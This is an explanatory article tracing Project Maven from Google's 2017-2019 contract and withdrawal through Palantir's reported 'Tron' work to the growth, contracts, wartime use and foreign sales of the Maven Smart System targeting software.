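# Palantir, "Tron" and Project Maven after Google's withdrawal

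## The 2019 report and the Google contract behind it

Project Maven is a United States Department of Defense programme that applies artificial intelligence to military intelligence. It began in April 2017, and at first its only task was to develop software that finds objects, such as vehicles and people, in drone video. Google worked on it from late 2017 until March 2019 and left after thousands of its employees protested. In December 2019 the news site Business Insider reported that Palantir was working on Maven, and that people inside the company called the work "Tron". Palantir, which the investor Peter Thiel co-founded, sells software that combines data from many sources, and its customers include the American military and immigration authorities.

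Later accounts often merge these events and describe Palantir as simply taking over Google's role in Maven. Whether that is right depends on what Google had been doing for the project and on how much Business Insider had established.

### More video than anyone could watch

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than the military could watch. Allen (2017), an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that a single drone produced many terabytes a day. A team of analysts working round the clock could use only a fraction of it. They spent most of their time on the tedious work of counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or slide. But the footage could also be very valuable. After a roadside bombing in Iraq, for example, analysts could rewind it to see who had planted the bomb and where they had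 come from.

Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine officer at the Pentagon, wanted software to take over part of this work. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, liked the idea and asked for a demonstration. A colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared, which impressed Work. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) retells this story from Katrina Manson's book on Maven, published the same year.

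He signed the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), on 26 April. In it he told the new team to start with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State, and to build the software into existing military systems in 90-day cycles. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan of the Air Force, who held a senior post in the Pentagon's intelligence office, directed the project, and Cukor ran it. According to Allen, the team began with six people, none of them an expert in AI or computer science.

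They set out to buy computer vision, software trained to find and label objects in images. People first label the contents of a large number of pictures by hand. A neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numbers, then processes those pictures. A training procedure repeatedly compares the network's output with the human labels and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Allen reported that Maven's labellers had marked more than 150,000 images by December 2017 and hoped to reach a million by the end of January. They needed so many because the same truck looks different from another height, at another angle or through a poorer camera.

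The trained model draws a box around each object in new video that matches a class it has learned and attaches a confidence level. Each marked object is called a detection. Cukor told a conference in the summer of 2017 that Maven would begin with 38 object classes, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three.

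Cukor told the same audience that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon", but its detections could be used for more than counting objects. Two editors of the military journal Over the Horizon interviewed Shanahan in November 2017 (OTH's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan*, 2018). He said that boxes and confidence levels already appeared on analysts' screens, but that analysts still needed geo-registration, which ties each box to a position on the ground and would "allow for targeting and other operational activities". Once a vehicle has coordinates, an officer can put it on a list of things to watch or a list of things to strike. The later quarrel at Google was largely about how much weight to give the possibility of strikes.

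Early accounts of how well the software worked conflict. Allen wrote in December 2017 that the first algorithms had reached analysts in the fight against the Islamic State that month and were winning strong praise. According to Manson, as summarised by Kraus, the team first deployed the software in Somalia, where special operators found it useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped the operators get some use out of it, but more than half of the detections were still wrong. Manson's account is probably the better guide to that first year, because she had hundreds of interviews and years of hindsight, while Allen was writing within weeks of delivery.

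### What Google had signed up for

Google was one supplier among several. Pellerin (2017) reported in *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges* that more than 100 companies attended a Maven industry day in October 2017. Shanahan told OTH the following month that four start-ups were each writing algorithms from the same data. He said a big internet company, which he did not name, was working on a harder problem, the imagery from Gorgon Stare, a sensor that films an area too wide for analysts to watch in full. He probably meant Google, which had signed its deal by September, though Kraus also lists Microsoft among the early partners.

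Google had no direct contract with the Pentagon. ECS Federal held the contract as prime contractor and paid Google as a subcontractor to do part of the work. The arrangement helped keep Google's name out of the news. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes emails in which Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, told colleagues that press releases needed the consent of both sides and that the Defense Department would say nothing about Google without the company's approval. Black expected the news to get out anyway and suggested that Google announce the deal on its own terms. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, feared that the press would treat the deal as "red meat", and Google made no announcement.

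The same emails contain larger figures for the contract than the one Google later gave its staff. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, said at a staff meeting in 2018 that the contract was "only" for $9 million. In September 2017, Black had written of a total deal of $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, and of spending budgeted at $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took the $250 million to be revenue that Google expected for itself, but Black's wording could equally describe the budget of the whole programme, of which Google would have had a share. On either reading, Google's executives did not regard Maven as a small job. They tied it to JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years, and Black called the Pentagon's fast-tracking of Google's security certification "priceless".

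Google also described the work modestly in public. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, broke the story on the technology site Gizmodo in March 2018. A Google spokesperson told them that the company was providing TensorFlow, its free, open-source machine learning toolkit, to help recognise objects in unclassified data, and that the uses were "non-offensive" only.

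An internal timeline obtained by The Intercept shows that Google was more closely involved. Shanahan visited a Google laboratory in October 2017 to meet 50 members of the team. A week later, Google staff went to Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, to meet the analysts who would test the product from June 2018. Google's engineers were building software to detect, classify and, to a limited extent, track objects, and were working with the military on the user interface. This custom work for the military is hard to reconcile with the picture of a company handing over free software.

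### The protest and the withdrawal

Word of Maven spread among Google employees in late February 2018. In early April, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking that Google leave Maven and promise never to build "warfare technology". By May the letter had close to 4,000 signatures and about a dozen employees were resigning, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018).

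Some employees thought that people, not algorithms, should do work that might end in a killing, and some wanted no military work at all. Others complained as much about management, because executives had promised an update on an ethics policy within weeks and had not produced it. Google replied that its technology flagged images for human review and was meant to save lives. In *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) pointed out that this defence was weak because some drones rely on this kind of image analysis to identify people for missile strikes.

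On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff at a weekly meeting that Google would not seek another contract. Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven* cites three people who told Gizmodo that she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Google published a set of AI principles soon afterwards.

Google kept its existing contract until it expired. The Intercept (2018) reported that work would continue through March 2019, when the 18-month term ended. A news-agency story, *Reports* (2018), gave the end of 2019, but 18 months from September 2017 is March 2019, and later reporting supports that date. As the end approached, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, repeated in an email that The Intercept obtained that Google would not renew the contract. He added that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work and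 run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers.

### Business Insider's report and the name "Tron"

Nine months later, Becky Peterson of Business Insider reported that Palantir was working on Maven. She wrote that the company was working with the Defense Department on AI to analyse video from drones. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven, the military AI program too unethical* (2019) and AI News (2019) both quoted the central passage of her report within about a day. Palantir staff, who are secretive about client names, called the project "Tron", after Steven Lisberger's 1982 film. The Next Web attributes the information to a person familiar with the project.

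The story relied on one anonymous insider, which is weak evidence, but its main claim has held up. Kraus reports, citing Manson's book, that Cukor began working with Palantir in 2018 on a platform to display Maven's detections. No independent source for the codename "Tron" has come to light. AI News and The Next Web both took it from the same sentence, so they count as one source. The name is plausible, and little else in the story depends on it, but it is best treated as something one person told one reporter.

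More importantly, the passage that both outlets quoted does not state what the work was worth, when it began or which office was paying for it. It also leaves unclear whether Palantir was a prime contractor or, like Google, a subcontractor. The nature of the work is uncertain too. Peterson's reference to AI that analyses video suggests computer-vision models like those Google had built, while Manson describes the interface that shows people what such models have found. A Pentagon spokesperson had told Conger and Cameron in 2018 that Maven did not disclose the names of its contractors and subcontractors.

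Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, did not clear it up either. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp defends his company's relationship with government agencies* quotes him telling an interviewer, "If this were true, I'd be very proud," which neither confirms nor denies the report. He then asked whether a soldier would trust a software company that "pulls the plug" once something becomes controversial, which sounds like a criticism of Google and leans towards confirming the report. But Karp also said it was common knowledge that soldiers used Palantir's software in war, and he could have made the same argument about that other work, so his answer adds little to the evidence.

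A second Business Insider report, in January 2020, went further. *Is Developing AI Targeting Capabilities For Drones 'This Generation's Manhattan Project'?*, a blog post by WNU Editor, preserves its opening. Two people with knowledge of a company-wide meeting that month said that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's president, had described Maven there as "this generation's Manhattan Project", after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The report also said that Palantir was expanding its work on Maven. If the two people were right, a senior executive had acknowledged the project in front of the staff, which is better evidence of Palantir's involvement than anything Karp said in public. However, this is still anonymous testimony through the same outlet. The comparison conveys how important Sankar wanted employees to think the work was, but it doesn't show what the software could do.

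### How the story changed in the retelling

Business Insider's January report described Palantir's work as helping drones identify enemy targets autonomously, which went well beyond the video analysis Peterson had described in December. Other outlets had already strayed further from his account. The Next Web said Palantir was building a system for the military to "deploy and monitor autonomous drones". AI News wrote about tracking the drones themselves, and used "Project Maven/Tron" as if Palantir's internal name were another name for the Pentagon's programme. Input, covering Sankar's remark, warned about drones that select targets automatically.

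These descriptions wrongly present the camera as what Maven was built to improve. Work's 2017 memo assigned the team to process drone video, and the software marked objects in it for an analyst to check. It did not launch or steer the aircraft. The worry behind these descriptions is fair, since a detection with coordinates can lead to a strike, but it applies equally when a human pilot flies the drone and a human officer gives the order.

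Some accounts also get the chronology wrong. The Next Web reported that a dozen Google employees left after Greene announced that the company would renew the contract. They were resigning in May 2018, before she announced on 1 June that Google would not renew it. Al-Monitor (2026) says Palantir took Google's place in 2024, more than four years after Peterson reported that the company was already working on Maven.

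## Whether Palantir took over Google's work

In December 2019 most outlets treated Palantir as Google's replacement. AI News reported that Palantir "took up" the Maven contract after Google dropped out, and GeekWire wrote soon afterwards that the company had "reportedly stepped in to fill the void". *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also describes Palantir as stepping in shortly after Google withdrew and remaining the project's main industry partner ever since.

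Katrina Manson's reporting supports this often repeated account. She spoke to Colonel Cukor every Friday for a year for her book on Maven, and found that he turned to Palantir because Google would not renew its contract, and that he asked Palantir for something he had expected Google to make. The result was the Maven Smart System, map-based software that shows Maven's detections together with other intelligence. Every American combatant command now uses it. Palantir took over from Google in the sense that it became the project's most important company.

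Jack Poulson, who traces technology companies' government contracts for the research group Tech Inquiry, called the "taken over" framing questionable. His reason, given in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (2023), was that public records did not make clear what Amazon and Microsoft were still doing on Maven. Manson's reporting gives this objection some support. In The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), an interview about the book, she said that Microsoft and Amazon took a "much bigger role" in the algorithms and computing after Google left, and that Cukor approached Palantir alongside that.

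Google had been supplying or planning several different things, and they did not all go to the same company.

### The detection algorithms

Start-ups were writing algorithms for Maven alongside Google, and Amazon had competed for the work that Google won, according to emails The Intercept obtained. The Pentagon therefore had other suppliers to turn to.

Outsiders learned which ones in September 2021. Poulson (2021), in *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)*, identified three Maven-related contracts held by ECS Federal, the prime contractor that had paid Google, and added up the money committed to each subcontractor. These were the four largest:

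| Subcontractor | Amount | Dates of entries | Work described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $31.6 million | July 2019 to October 2020 | Models for drone video; automated analysis of wide-area imagery |
| Clarifai, an AI start-up | $25.2 million | August 2019 to March 2021 | Models for drone video and satellite images; facial recognition |
| Palantir | $24.2 million | December 2018 | "Software licenses" |
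| Amazon Web Services | $19.2 million | February to October 2020 | Models to detect and classify objects in drone video; forecasting for COVID-19 relief |

Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, rounded the Microsoft and Amazon sums to $30 million and $20 million and concluded that the two companies "quietly took over" from Google. For the algorithms, that fits the evidence better than the story about Palantir. Microsoft seems the closest to a direct successor. Part of its money was for work on imagery from sensors that film a very wide area, which Google had probably been working on too, and its first entry dates from four months after Google's contract ended. Microsoft's sum is also about twice the $15 million that Google's sales team had expected from its 18 months.

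However, Microsoft was already one of Maven's early partners, so it probably expanded its work when Google left. Microsoft and Amazon both stayed for some time. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes the Maven team calling both companies for better algorithms in early 2022, when models trained on deserts failed to recognise Russian tanks in the Ukrainian snow. This partly answers Poulson's question about their later roles, up to that year.

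### Why the subcontracts were hard to see

Microsoft's first entry was two years old when Poulson published. The delay had a lot to do with how the government records its purchases. Its main contracts database, the Federal Procurement Data System, covers what agencies pay prime contractors. Payments from prime contractors to other firms appear on a different site, USASpending.gov, where readers have to know which contract to open. ECS Federal's three contracts were named Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche. Poulson had to connect each to Maven through mentions in the descriptions of smaller subcontracts, such as a $1 million job to "support Project Maven's High Altitude" work.

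Google's name is missing even from these entries, although the Pentagon had confirmed that Google worked under ECS Federal. Poulson told Marketplace, the American radio programme, that such arrangements are "purposefully obscured". He suggested that Google's subcontract was either undisclosed or went through Carahsoft, a reseller of other companies' software.

Carahsoft is an unlikely answer because its entries begin in May 2020, more than a year after Google left. Google's subcontract probably belonged to an earlier ECS Federal contract that Poulson's search missed. The oldest of the three contracts, Kubera, started on 28 September 2018, a year after Google signed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead 'Project Maven' Move Within DOD* dates ECS Federal's role as Maven's main support contractor to September 2017, the month of Google's deal.

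The table is good evidence that Microsoft and Clarifai were building detection models from 2019, and Amazon from 2020, but not of who was doing what before then. It also cannot show how Google's share compared with anyone else's.

### What became of Google's own models

According to Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, the military used Google's algorithms in Afghanistan until Google's contract ended in 2019. The Maven team kept using them after Google left, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

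Kraus does not name the company, but it was almost certainly Xnor.ai, a Seattle start-up whose image-recognition software could run on very small devices. The Information's *Apple Ends AI Startup's Work on 'Project Maven' After Acquisition* reported in January 2020 that Apple had just bought Xnor.ai and ended its part in Maven, citing a person familiar with the matter. That article does not connect Xnor.ai with Google's algorithms, so the identification is an inference, but Apple is very unlikely to have bought two Maven contractors within a few weeks and shut down the Maven work of both. Xnor.ai does not appear in Poulson's list of subcontractors, perhaps because it was working with Clarifai, as GeekWire notes, and Clarifai was paying it.

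In early 2019, Kent Walker told Google's staff that an unnamed technology company would take over the work. He called the expiring deal an "image-recognition contract" and said Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor (The Intercept (2019)). That vendor may have been Xnor.ai, though no source confirms it. Xnor.ai fits better than Palantir because it did image recognition and somebody had to start maintaining Google's models that month. Microsoft and Amazon are less likely, since Walker expected the new vendor to run some of the work on Google's cloud servers and both companies sell rival cloud services.

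### The computing

Walker also wrote in his email that the new vendor could rent Google's basic cloud service, though not its AI products, for "some workloads", so Google did not give up all of the computing. Google would not tell The Intercept which workloads these were or how it would be paid.

Most of the rest seems to have gone to Amazon. In October 2019 ECS Federal hired a firm to move Maven's software, including its drone video, into what Poulson identified as Amazon's cloud region for secret data. In 2020 ECS paid a subsidiary of the software company SAP to run Maven applications in Amazon's classified clouds. Manson also names Microsoft, but the subcontract descriptions that Poulson published mention Microsoft only in connection with its models.

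Google may have left little computing for anyone to take over. Manson describes Maven's first deployments as "pre-cloud", meaning that the team had to install algorithms on older military systems, one set of security checks at a time. The move to Amazon's servers was probably in large part work that Google had never done.

### The "Google Earth for war"

Palantir took on the interface. Cukor wanted a single digital map covered in white dots. A user would click on a dot to see the object's coordinates and elevation, what it was, and whatever else the military knew about it.

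Google was Cukor's first choice to build this, Manson said in a podcast interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Cukor tried DeepMind and then Google Brain, the company's two leading AI research groups, without success. He ended up with Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, and hoped it would provide both the detection algorithms and what Manson calls "a kind of Google Earth for war".

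Emails from Google managers, which Gizmodo obtained in 2018, are good evidence that the map was part of Google's plans and that Cukor did not invent the connection afterwards to make Palantir look like a natural successor. According to Quartz's summary of the emails, Google had pitched a "Google-earth-like" tool that would let a user click on a building and "see everything associated with it". The tool would also follow vehicles, people and crowds across a whole city in near real time. But Google seems never to have delivered the map. By Manson's account, when Google declined to renew its contract, Cukor realised he would not get the map from the company.

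Cukor had first visited Palantir in about 2009, and in 2011 he helped introduce its data platform to American forces in Afghanistan, where it had 250 users within eight weeks, according to Kraus. The platform combined reports that units had kept separately, which at one point revealed that American forces had raided the same place at least 20 times. So in 2018 he rang Aki Jain, one of Palantir's early engineers, and said, "It's been a minute, can I come see you?" He flew out to make his pitch.

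Palantir, whose business was analysing data, was reluctant when Cukor offered it the job of displaying the output of other companies' models. Manson's sources told her that the company doubted AI would take off and did not want to make only a "fancy user interface". Cukor persuaded it to take part. Over about six months, Palantir developed a pilot version in competition with other organisations, some of which dropped out. According to Kraus, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory was also working on a platform. Manson thinks Cukor expected Palantir to win all along.

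Nearly everything known about the call and the pilot comes from Manson, whose main source was Cukor, and he has an interest in how people see his choice of Palantir. But her account includes details that are unflattering to both sides, and the procurement data fit it. Google decided on 1 June 2018 not to renew, and Palantir's $24.2 million entry for software licences dates from that December. If Cukor called soon after Google's decision, the licences came at about the end of the six months.

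Palantir was therefore being paid under a Maven-related contract while Google's own contract still had about three months to run. The December 2019 reports described the arrangement as new when it was at least a year old.

The $24.2 million does not fit with what Manson was told, that Palantir made little money from Maven at first. The licences may have covered more than the pilot, since ECS Federal used the Kubera contract for many kinds of AI work, but the two-word description is too short to confirm this. Palantir did not answer Poulson's questions about it.

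### Business Insider's wording

The Next Web quoted Peterson as describing Palantir's work as AI "that can analyze video feeds from aerial drones". That would accurately describe Microsoft's subcontract, but it does not fit what is known of Palantir's work. Palantir's only public entry from that period is for licences, while the entries for Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai all mention models for video. According to Manson, Palantir was building the display. CSIS says that Palantir stepped in for Google, but it also distinguishes the Maven Smart System from the detection models that feed it, and notes that a government agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, later handled the production of computer-vision models.

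Peterson's source was probably describing what Maven as a whole did, and the description became attached to Palantir's part in it. In a sense the mistake is small, because an analyst using Palantir's software would have seen drone video with detections marked on it. Palantir may have done some modelling that has never become public, but there is no positive evidence of this, and the company's reluctance to take on even the interface makes it less likely.

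Poulson's doubts about the "taken over" story are justified for the image recognition, which by Walker's own description was the purpose of Google's expiring contract. That work went to Microsoft, Amazon, Clarifai and, for a few months, probably Xnor.ai. The older account holds for the interface, although Palantir inherited an idea from Google rather than a working product. People looking back from 2026 understandably remember a single handover, because the interface later became the best-known part of Maven.

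A few documents could settle most of the remaining questions. The statement of work for Google's subcontract would show how far Google had got with the map. The order behind Palantir's licences would show whether they included any computer vision, and the transition papers from early 2019 would identify Walker's vendor. None of these is likely to appear soon. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. The Pentagon has also confirmed that it removed the $142 million Pavement contract from public databases, citing rules that allow it to withhold records for national security and other reasons (Poulson, in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*). That contract included $12.4 million of Microsoft's work on drone video. Tech Inquiry has kept a copy.

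## How Palantir's part grew into the Maven Smart System

There is no public figure for what Palantir earned from the Maven pilot in 2018 and 2019, since the $24.2 million in licences may have covered other work, but Manson's sources described the sum as small. In September 2020, Palantir started on a Maven contract worth $91.2 million. By 2025 the Pentagon had authorised spending more than ten times that amount on the Maven Smart System (MSS).

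### What the contract figures measure

The main figures come from Poulson, who read the Pentagon's 2023 purchasing notice, and from two news reports, Breaking Defense's *New contract expands Maven AI's users 'from hundreds to thousands' worldwide* and Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting.

| Date | Amount | What the figure measures |
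|---|---|---|
| September 2020 to November 2022 | $91.2 million | Value of a Maven contract that had ended |
| By May 2023 | $56.1 million | Money paid out so far on a related AI contract |
| May 2023 | $13 million | A sole-source purchase to follow the first contract |
| May 2024 | $480 million | Ceiling of a new five-year contract |
| June 2024 | $153 million | First order under the new contract |
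| May 2025 | $1.3 billion | Ceiling after the Pentagon raised it |

These amounts cannot be added together. A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend. The government commits money when it places an order, and pays as it receives the licences or the work. In 2024 the Pentagon's first order was for a little under a third of the ceiling, and the rest was an option to add more commands and features later. The $1.3 billion ceiling replaced the $480 million one, so adding them would count the same contract twice. The new ceiling also doesn't show how much the Pentagon has ordered. Only the $56.1 million in the table is definitely money that Palantir received.

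Breaking Defense dates Palantir's prototype award to 2021, which seems to conflict with a contract that began on 29 September 2020. The article quotes Shannon Clark, a Palantir executive, who said that "the prototype began in 2021" and that the company then gave it to a few users at each of several headquarters. Clark may have been dating the start of that work rather than the contract, or she may have meant the government's fiscal year 2021, which began two days after the contract did. She may also have been referring to the related AI contract, whose starting date Poulson does not give. The 2021 prototype came well after the 2018 pilot, so it was not Palantir's entry into Maven.

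### From a detection to a strike

The name "Maven Smart System" became public with the May 2023 notice. CSIS has since described how the software works, drawing on Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir documents and Manson's book.

If a drone films a truck, a computer-vision model can detect it and draw a yellow box around it, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label. The Maven Smart System (MSS) then shows the truck as a point on a map, along with other information the military has about the area. This can include radar, intercepted communications, documents, and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. The version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

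If an officer decides the truck is a target, the software lists the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. An algorithm ranks them, and the officer can compare their distance, time to strike and fuel needs. The officer picks one and orders the strike from the same screen. Afterwards, drone or satellite video of the site appears in MSS so staff can judge whether the strike worked.

Most of these steps existed before MSS, but staff had to carry information by hand from one system to the next. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that the same sequence once took eight or nine systems, and Cukor has estimated that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cukor's figure is surely rough, but it helps to explain why an interface became the most valuable part of Maven, although Palantir had feared in 2018 that it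 would be making only a "fancy user interface". In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee, Stanley argued that the best computer-vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow".

Palantir later added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Analysts can ask MSS questions in plain English, have it look for patterns across thousands of detections, or have it suggest courses of action. The model has been Claude, made by Anthropic, which is now in dispute with the Pentagon. An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. CSIS repeats these figures, but no published test supports them, so they are best read as one insider's impression.

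Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets. This fits the sequence above, in which a person selects the target and gives the order, but it doesn't show how carefully that person checks what the software presents. CSIS writes that MSS can speed up targeting without losing rigour, but its evidence is mostly about speed and staffing.

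### Exercises, Ukraine and Iran

The 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that can deploy at short notice, began testing Maven's software in 2020. The system's best-known statistic comes from an assessment, quoted by CSIS, of the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024. The assessment found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using MSS could match the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

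The result is impressive and comes from outside Palantir, but it compares a corps in an exercise with an earlier cell fighting a war. The count of 20 also leaves out the engineers who maintain the software and its data connections, and the people elsewhere who train the models. The staff savings are probably large, but a ratio of a hundred to one overstates them.

The war in Ukraine was the software's first big test against a modern army. In March 2023 an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which had taken over much of Maven, said that a military partner had taken some of the technology to Europe to monitor the crisis there. He probably meant the 18th Airborne Corps. According to Manson, the Americans supplied up to 267 "points of interest", a term used instead of "targets", in a single day in 2022. That figure measures how much information they supplied, not how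 many strikes succeeded. The models had performed badly in the snow early that year.

The system then spread quickly. Clark said in May 2024 that the new contract would expand it from hundreds of users to thousands. Sankar told a House committee the same year that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, which seems high, because CSIS puts the number at just over 20,000 in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gives about 50,000 users for January 2026 and more than 100,000 for that September in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In October the Marine Corps opened MSS to all its commands, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

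Mazol attributed much of the recent growth to the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 and which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. According to CSIS, American forces used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Stanley later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to MSS. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) quotes the defence website War on the Rocks as saying only that the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion. The second comparison is easier to interpret because it names a particular campaign, but the number of targets struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available.

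Stanley's figures for speed are inconsistent. He told the subcommittee that the Pentagon had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and a page later that the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He may have been describing different tasks, such as finding one target and agreeing on a whole list. He also runs the office in charge of MSS and was arguing for its budget. His testimony is good evidence that the military relied heavily on the system, but weaker evidence of how much faster targeting became.

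A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That average does not show how long officers spent on each, because planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war and several teams can work at once. But the pace makes the quality of human review an important question, and the Pentagon's figures for targets and users do not measure that quality. A count of targets struck also includes any hit by mistake. Weeks, who writes for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, counts a primary school in Minab, where at least 120 children died, among the first day's targets. The Trump administration has not formally accepted responsibility. Weeks offers no evidence of what part MSS played in that strike, if any, so the strike is not evidence that the software failed.

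### The order to make it permanent

On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered in a letter that MSS become a program of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. A program of record is a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the Pentagon budget. Reuters reviewed the letter and reported it later that month. Feinberg also moved oversight of MSS from NGA to Stanley's office and gave the Army responsibility for future contracts with Palantir.

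The change matters mainly because of funding. Managers of a prototype have to find money year by year, often from several offices, while managers of a program of record can plan ahead. The Pentagon asked for more than $1.5 billion in its 2027 budget request to give more of the military access to MSS, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). CSIS gives $2.3 billion, but that figure includes a second system, the Joint Fires Network. Both figures are requests, and Congress may approve less.

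Feinberg ordered program-of-record status in March 2026, to take effect by the end of September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. In May, Stanley described the transition as still under way. In August, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options", which suggests the decision was not final. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as something Feinberg had ordered. Neither the Pentagon nor a major news organisation appears to have confirmed since then that it took effect.

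Some of the confusion comes from an earlier program of record with nearly the same name. Project Maven became a program of record after it moved to NGA in 2023, according to Intelligence Community News's *Palantir expands Maven Smart System*. The Wikipedia article *Project Maven* gives the date as 7 November 2023. That decision covered NGA's wider program, including its detection models, whereas Feinberg's order covered the software Palantir built.

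Some also questioned what MSS had achieved beyond targeting. The Pentagon wants it to be central to a larger plan to link every service's sensors, weapons and commanders. Anonymous sources told DefenseScoop in August that the department had disclosed little progress in moving from scattered deployments to use at that scale. CSIS cites a similar criticism from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the plan and was not tracking progress towards specific goals.

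### Sales abroad

NATO was an early foreign customer. Its communications agency and Palantir finalised the purchase of a NATO version on 25 March 2025, according to the Wikipedia article.

Poland followed on 27 November 2026 with a five-year contract for about $300 million. Jones (2026), in *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool*, reports that the Polish version will be called Saturn and that talks went back to 2023. The defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said every branch of the armed forces would benefit.

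Poland's defence ministry seems to have expected worries about relying on an American company. In a statement that Weeks quotes, it said the software would run inside the military's own closed network. Palantir would have no access to the data or encryption keys, and no remote access to the system. If the contract holds to this, Palantir cannot use the software to read Polish intelligence, or switch it off remotely. Poland would still need the company for new versions and for a renewal after five years. By then Polish staff will have built their working habits around Saturn, leaving Poland in roughly the Pentagon's current position.

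### Why Palantir kept winning

Cukor and Sankar maintain that Palantir won because it had the best product. The exercise results and the growth in users support their claim. The Pentagon also tried other companies, in the 2018 pilot and outside it. Poulson notes reports that Rebellion Defense, a rival start-up, failed in its work on Maven.

Cukor had long known Palantir, and critics suspect he favoured it. He faced complaints over his conduct, but Manson understands that none was upheld. On this evidence, improper favour is unproven. But it is fair to say that Palantir started with an advantage, because Cukor ran the project and already knew and liked its software.

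The case that the Pentagon became dependent on Palantir is much better documented. Officials had to justify buying from the company without competition, and in the May 2023 notice they wrote that competing systems did not meet the requirement because they would need "dozens, if not hundreds, of additional data integrations". An integration is a connection that lets the software read a particular source, such as a radar feed or an intelligence database. Palantir had been making these connections for years under earlier government contracts. Clark presented this to reporters as a selling point in 2024, saying the new contract would build on ten years of such work.

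Palantir therefore qualified in 2023 partly because it already had the job. That is not necessarily improper. Switching would require hundreds of new connections, which would take time and money, and a commander in a crisis would have good reason to avoid it. But the same argument will apply at every renewal, and it grows stronger with each source Palantir connects. The research behind the notice could also be more reassuring. A company whose name the Pentagon redacted did the research, and the consultations listed include regular meetings with the heads of data-labelling firms. Those firms prepare the pictures that train computer-vision models, so they are not an obvious choice to judge rival map software.

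The 2024 contract is weak evidence for either side. Breaking Defense calls it a sole-source award, made after the Pentagon determined that no other company could meet its needs. The Pentagon's announcement lists one bid, which in practice amounts to the same thing. A single bid could mean that rivals had nothing as good, or that they saw no point in competing with a company whose software was already in place.

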